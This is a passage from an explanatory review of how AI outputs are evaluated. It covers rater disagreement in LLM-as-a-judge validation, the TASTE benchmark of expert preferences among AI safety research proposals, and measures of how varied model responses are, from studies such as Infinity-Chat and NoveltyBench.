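The first version of the study tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected with response sets. A later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the test to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a performance loss of up to 31%. The wider test makes it much less likely that the problem is specific to toxicity or to one dataset.

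The 31% is a maximum, so the typical loss must be smaller. The comparison also measures judges against response sets, which gives some advantage to the method that uses them. That standard is reasonable if people tick "both" because they mean it, but some may tick it to avoid thinking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* raised a similar doubt about whether people can reliably report that two options are incomparable. Still, forcing people to pick one option leaves this uncertainty in place, and the votes no longer show it.

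### Average the disagreement or keep it

People who build datasets have long treated disagreement as noise to average out. They have good reason to when a question has a correct answer. If each rater independently gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time, the majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's error rates and gives more weight to the more reliable raters.

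Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do something similar for a panel of language-model judges. A plain average counts every judge equally, although some are much noisier than others. Qian and colleagues add one number per judge, d, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp((u(B) − u(A)) / d))

A judge with a small d responds sharply to differences in quality. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a judge with d = 0.5 should prefer A 88% of the time, and one with d = 2 only 62% of the time. A program estimates the scores and every judge's d together from the judges' comparisons alone. On established datasets of machine-written text, the resulting rankings were consistently better than those from averaging. Judges whose preferences formed fewer cycles also tended to get lower values of d.

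The method needs no human labels, but it assumes there is one ranking to find. Suppose four judges prefer short answers and a fifth prefers thorough ones. The fifth may be perfectly consistent, but the program will give it a high d and its verdicts little weight because they don't fit the shared ranking. The model cannot represent a judge that reliably applies a different standard.

The opposing view is that the data should often record disagreement. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) attacked the belief that each item has one correct label. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave raters more context. Barbara Plank called such disagreement "human label variation"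 in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), and argued that it affects how researchers should collect data, train models and evaluate them.

More recently, *BayesJudge* has applied the idea to judges, and the makers of Infinity-Chat collected 25 ratings per item to preserve the information in split votes. Someone who wants a judge to reproduce the whole distribution can score it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one of the measures that Guerdan and colleagues consider:

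divergence = sum over options of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the probability the judge gives it. If people split 60 to 40, a judge that says 60% and 40% scores a perfect 0. A judge that says 95% and 5% scores 0.56, even though it picks the same winner and would look just as good against a gold label.

Adding raters makes a majority label more stable, but it doesn't resolve a real difference of opinion. If 60% of a large population considers the sarcastic reply toxic, a random panel of 101 people will return a majority for "toxic" about 98% of the time, even though 40% of the population disagrees. A larger panel also gives a better estimate of how opinion is split, but this is useful only if someone records the split.

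But keeping every vote also causes problems. In the careless group, 40 votes came from misreading, so a judge scores best by matching raters' mistakes along with their opinions. In the undecided group, it scores best by imitating random choices. The distribution of forced choices is therefore a poor target unless evaluators have first reduced errors and let raters give more than one answer.

The better approach depends mostly on why raters disagree. Averaging suits disagreement caused by rater error, and response sets suit cases where people find several options equally reasonable. If raters interpret an instruction differently and the evaluators meant only one of the readings, they should clarify it. Otherwise, they should report how many people hold each view. A content filter still has to allow or block every reply, so it needs a cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy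 choice, and evaluators who have kept the distribution of ratings can change it later without collecting new ones.

### TASTE: a benchmark made from partial agreement

Experts disagree too, even about their own field. *TASTE*, a benchmark published in August 2026, tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton, who created it, tried to get reliable labels from experts who at first agreed hardly more often than chance. Anthropic, where two of the three work, explains that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for tasks this hard to verify. Because people often disagree, the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree.

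The researchers built it as follows:

1. They took 93 research proposals by people in the field and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have motivated them. After adding some questions of their own and filtering the list, they had 45.
2. Opus 4.6 wrote 135 new proposals, three per question.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three.
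4. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each person could then revise the scores.
5. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after the discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166.

This left 92 pairs involving 50 proposals. The gold label for each pair is one confident researcher's preference and not a majority vote.

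#### Did discussion help?

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who hadn't influenced that researcher. The table shows how often their preferences agreed on proposals written for the same question.

| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
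| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper emphasises the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of keeping only confident judgements. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement. It may have made confidence more informative, since agreement rose from 59% to 68% among confident researchers and fell among the rest. But the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, and the rise from 59% could easily be due to chance.

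Requiring a gap of two points had a clearer effect. It raised agreement from 64% to 79% for proposals written for different questions, which supplied many more pairs.

Transcripts of the discussions show what the researchers disagreed about. A language model sorted the reasons.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
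| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for about a third of the disagreements, and discussion can often resolve them. Different expectations are harder to resolve in an hour, but they concern facts, such as whether a technique will generalise, which an experiment can test. Researchers can also disagree about how much novelty should count compared with importance, which no experiment can determine. The low agreement rate therefore combines mistakes, questions whose answers nobody knows yet and questions that may have no answer.

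#### How the models did

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched them on about 41%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would match them on 77%. With 92 pairs, guessing could produce scores from about 40% to 60%, so Fable 5's result is borderline and every other model's is within that range. The real uncertainty is larger because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

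Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. Of the models tested at different effort levels, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but with only 18 such pairs, that amounts to about three more correct judgments.

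Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest they often used the examples to learn which techniques particular researchers liked. This could raise a model's score without improving its judgement of research.

The 19 models came out over less than a year, and apart from Fable 5, the later models' scores were no easier to distinguish from guessing than those of the earlier ones. The lowest score, 41%, may be bad luck. A score far below 41% would mean that a model consistently prefers the proposals that researchers reject, which is a different failing from being unable to tell those proposals from the others.

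A reader of the forum post *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair test. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, while the models wrote few tokens, couldn't search the web and had nobody to discuss the proposals with. The researchers' time limit is the more serious problem, because it affects the labels. A model that spent hours on each proposal might reach better conclusions but match the researchers' quick ones less often.

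### What a score means when experts partly agree

It is tempting to read 77% as the maximum score, but the maximum may be higher. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If agreement is 77%, a is about 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the labels are correct. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match only 87% of the labels, because the other 13% are wrong. A model that matches 60% of the labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

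Now suppose that neither proposal is better, and that on every pair 87% of researchers prefer one of them. Two researchers will again agree 77% of the time, and a model that always predicts the majority's preference will again match 87% of the labels. The score and the agreement rate therefore can't show whether a model has excellent judgement or is good at predicting opinion.

The maximum also depends on how the disagreement is spread. If researchers are unanimous on 54% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 46%, they still agree 77% of the time overall. But nobody can predict the evenly split pairs, so no model can expect to score above 77%. Depending on the spread, the maximum lies somewhere between 77% and 87%. (This treats the researchers who supplied the labels as typical, although Baig and colleagues selected the most confident judgements.)

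They had to filter the data because, by the same formula, even a perfect model would be expected to match at most about 62% of the labels at the original agreement rate of 53%. An excellent model would therefore score little better than a coin toss. Filtering makes the test more informative, but it also removes many of the closer calls, which are probably where a research team most needs advice. A high score on TASTE would show that a model can recognise the clearest differences between proposals, but it would be little evidence that the model can judge the closer ones. The ten researchers were recruited through two organisations, so they may also share preferences that the rest of the field doesn't.

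When raters disagree, evaluators can make scores easier to interpret by publishing alongside them the rate at which humans agree on the same items, and by reporting contested items separately instead of deleting them.

Another option is to use more reviewers or a different kind of verdict. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. This test is much larger but covers a narrower question, whether the method is sound. Personal priorities have less influence on that judgement than on whether a proposal is good, but the labels are still opinions.

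*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures results instead of relying on expert opinion. A model designs experiments for one of eight research problems, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing power the model needs to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't contradict the poor results on TASTE, because the two benchmarks measure different skills. TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it can't test whether a model would choose a problem worth solving, and disagreements about importance never arise.

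## Scoring the range of answers a model gives

Most of the benchmarks described so far collect one response per prompt. Suppose two models answer the user whose colleague keeps taking credit for her work, and both advise her to talk to him. A judge would probably score them equally. But if 100 users asked the same question, the first model might give all of them that advice, while the second might tell 50 to talk to the colleague, 30 to go to the manager and 20 to keep records. The second model covers more of the acceptable answers, but a score based on one response can't show this. To measure it, an evaluator has to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them.

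### Two measures of variety

The first measure is average pairwise similarity. A program turns each response into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. For k responses,

average similarity = sum of the similarities of all pairs / (k × (k − 1) / 2)

The second measure is the number of distinct answers among k samples, which requires a rule for when two answers are the same. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

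Suppose a model writes ten metaphors about time. Any two that compare time to a river have a similarity of 0.9, and any two that use different images have a similarity of 0.7.

| Ten responses | Distinct answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rivers | 1 | 0.90 |
| Nine rivers and a thief | 2 | 0.86 |
| Five rivers and five thieves | 2 | 0.79 |
| Ten different images | 10 | 0.70 |

Ten responses make 45 pairs. In the second row, 36 pairs share an image and nine don't, so the average is (36 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.7) / 45 = 0.86. The second and third rows have the same number of distinct answers, although a user is five times as likely to get a thief in the third. The average distinguishes these rows, but it is harder to interpret because even ten responses with different images average 0.70.

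### Infinity-Chat

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models vary on real requests. They revised the paper in October 2026. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, comes from WildChat's logs:

1. They kept non-toxic English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models, which left 37,426.
2. GPT-4o screened out greetings, questions about the model itself and meaningless text. It also reworded unclear queries and decided whether each query had one good answer or several. This produced 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones.
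3. GPT-4o sorted the open-ended queries into six categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 subcategories. People agreed with 74.7% of its labels.

To check the screening, the researchers showed 100 of the open-ended queries to three people each. For 89% of the queries, a majority agreed that the query was open-ended. People also estimated how many reasonable answers each query had. They said more than 20 in about 35% of cases and fewer than three in 19%, and their estimates for the same query often differed widely.

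The researchers then sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts, using settings that kept most of the models' randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8. Different models' responses to the same prompt had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts. Responses were only slightly more varied when prompts allowed more good answers, with an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts that at least one person thought had more than 20 good answers and 0.837 on the rest.

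In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time. They report that the 1,250 responses formed just two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### Similar embeddings, different ideas

Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a language and usually a format, so their embeddings will be fairly similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, estimated this similarity using responses from 43 of the original models. They selected pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

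Comparing these similarity scores with those for unrelated prompts therefore makes models look more repetitive than they are. But answers with different ideas don't account for all of the high scores. In Infinity-Chat, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the metaphors without embeddings, by having Claude Fable 5 read 2,150 responses from the 43 models and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The responses therefore have one dominant image and a long tail of rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of 12 topics they tried with newer models, so it is an extreme example. These corrections are fair, but the responses are still very repetitive.

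Embeddings are a mediocre guide to what people consider similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people rated how similar 90 pairs of responses were in meaning. Their ratings correlated at 0.42 with the similarity of whole-response embeddings and at 0.61 with a measure that matched the responses sentence by sentence. Whole-response embeddings also missed most differences in form, such as whether a response used a list.

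### How people compare

Human writers might also repeat one another, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Infinity-Chat has no human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three prompts, but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using answers that volunteers had written for an older dataset. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages, with about three human answers per prompt, and sampled 50 responses to each prompt from each of 23 open models.

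| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since no person answered the same question 50 times. Responses from different models were more alike than answers from different people in all 13 languages except Basque. The models' responses were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores, so Davey and colleagues cut every response to 500 characters and measured how many four-character sequences two responses shared. The gap between repeated responses from one model and answers from different people remained, but the researchers didn't repeat this check for different models.

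In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided the need for embeddings by asking for one-word answers and counting exact matches. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt was simply to pick a word.

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of the students listed "oak" first. The students were more uniform when naming a country, because two thirds of them named their own. One-word answers are weak evidence about essays or advice, but they show that the convergence is not only an artefact of embeddings.

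### Are newer models more varied?

Most of the evidence suggests that newer models don't give more varied answers than older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average similarity of 0.805 on metaphors, in line with the original study. Qiu and colleagues compared open models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. Of 25 features, 22 changed significantly within individual models, and in 17 of those the newer models' output was more repetitive. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer chat models also use less varied grammar and vocabulary than older ones, while human news writing has stayed the same.

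It is less clear whether different models are becoming more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured the distance (1 minus similarity) between responses from different companies' models. On a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe, average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat's 100 prompts, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

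Qiu and colleagues found a similar decline in embedding distance, of 10% over two years. But when they matched responses sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. Newer models' responses may have more similar themes but different details. People's ratings agreed better with the sentence-level measure, so the decline in embedding distance is weak evidence that models' ideas are converging.

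The trend also differs between companies. In Parikh's test, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers with successive releases. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, the most conventional of the 105 models, but some later ones, including Sonnet 5.5, gave less conventional answers. Parikh found no clear trend across the six largest model lines after separating small models from large ones.

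### Variety and quality

Variety isn't useful if the responses are bad, and a model that produced gibberish would look very varied. Davey and colleagues saw this with very small models in Japanese and Basque.

NoveltyBench addresses the problem with a score that combines variety and quality. It has 100 handwritten prompts and 1,000 from WildChat, and samples ten responses to each. The score assumes that after each response, the user asks for another one with probability p:

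utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × sum over i from 1 to k of p^(i − 1) × q(i)

Here q(i) is the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8, so the weights for three responses are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. A model that gives the same answer of quality 8 three times scores 0.41 × 8 = 3.3, while a model that gives three different answers of quality 6 scores 6.

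| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers but had lower utility than the largest Llama, so much of its variety evidently added little value. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of the 20 models tested. A perfect answer repeated ten times would score only 2.24, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low score doesn't mean its answers were poor. The program that decided whether two answers were equivalent matched human labels on 79% of test pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

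The quality scores come from a reward model, and Infinity-Chat's human ratings raise doubts about such scores. For each of 50 prompts, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 responses and 25 people compare each of ten pairs of responses, for 31,250 ratings in total. They compared the results with scores from six reward models, four judges and 56 language models, whose scores were based on the probability they assigned to each response. All three kinds of score matched the average human rating less well when responses were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

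Part of that drop is unavoidable. If people give several responses nearly the same average rating, small errors in a reward model's scores will change their order. This is still a problem in practice, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally, and a developer who trains on those scores will teach the language model to favour one of them.

Current models can meet a task's stated requirements and still fall short on originality. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) tests the design of user interfaces. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied 99.2% of the criteria, slightly more than the human designs (98.0%). Diversity makes up half of the overall score, on which the human designs got 92.3 and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 65.5. The average for models is 50. Nine tenths of the diversity score measures originality and one tenth measures range, so a model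 can rank high while producing a narrow set of designs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, came 15th for range.

### When one answer is enough

Many users ask only once. Someone who needs a salmon recipe for tonight is no worse off if the model would give everyone else the same one. For these users, p is zero, and the utility formula reduces to the quality of the first response. By that measure, the larger models in NoveltyBench did better than the smaller ones.

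The loss appears when many people ask. If a thousand students request an idea for a short story and most get the same one, each may be satisfied, but their teachers will read the same story over and over. Some prompts also call for randomness. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times to roll an imaginary 20-sided die and got 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Any one of these is a perfectly good roll, and only the set reveals the problem. (The eight people they asked weren't very random either, since six of them gave a number above 12.)

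Users may sometimes prefer consistency. When asked five times for the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota each time, while eight people named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a model should imitate the eight people or behave like one person with a settled opinion. It therefore makes sense to score variety only on prompts where different content is useful, and to report it separately from quality.

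Users can also ask a model for alternatives. When the researchers kept a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of eight human writers. A benchmark can use separate conversations to test the variety users get by default, and a single conversation to test how much variety the model can offer on request.

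### Collecting answers from several models

Dataset builders often collect responses from several models to learn what good answers to a prompt look like. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may add less variety than expected. In Davey and colleagues' data, switching models added more variety than sampling the same model again, but less than asking different people. Parikh counted only the most frequent answer from each of 105 models and found as much variety as an even split between 2.2 answers per category, compared with 8.9 for people.

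If a builder collects 20 metaphors about time from models that behave like the 43 Schaeffer and colleagues examined, about 18 will mention a river. An image that occurs in 1% of the models' responses has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of appearing at least once among the 20, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 responses.

If the builder treats the collection as the full set of acceptable answers, a response with a new idea will look like an error. Similarly, testing a rubric on two good responses written by two models may miss a criterion that is too narrow, because both responses may take the same approach.

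Asking for originality helps only somewhat. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but didn't significantly increase the number of ideas.

The NoveltyBench results suggest that showing a model the answers already collected and asking for something different is more promising. Builders should also include answers from people with different backgrounds, preferably written under supervision or before chatbots became common.
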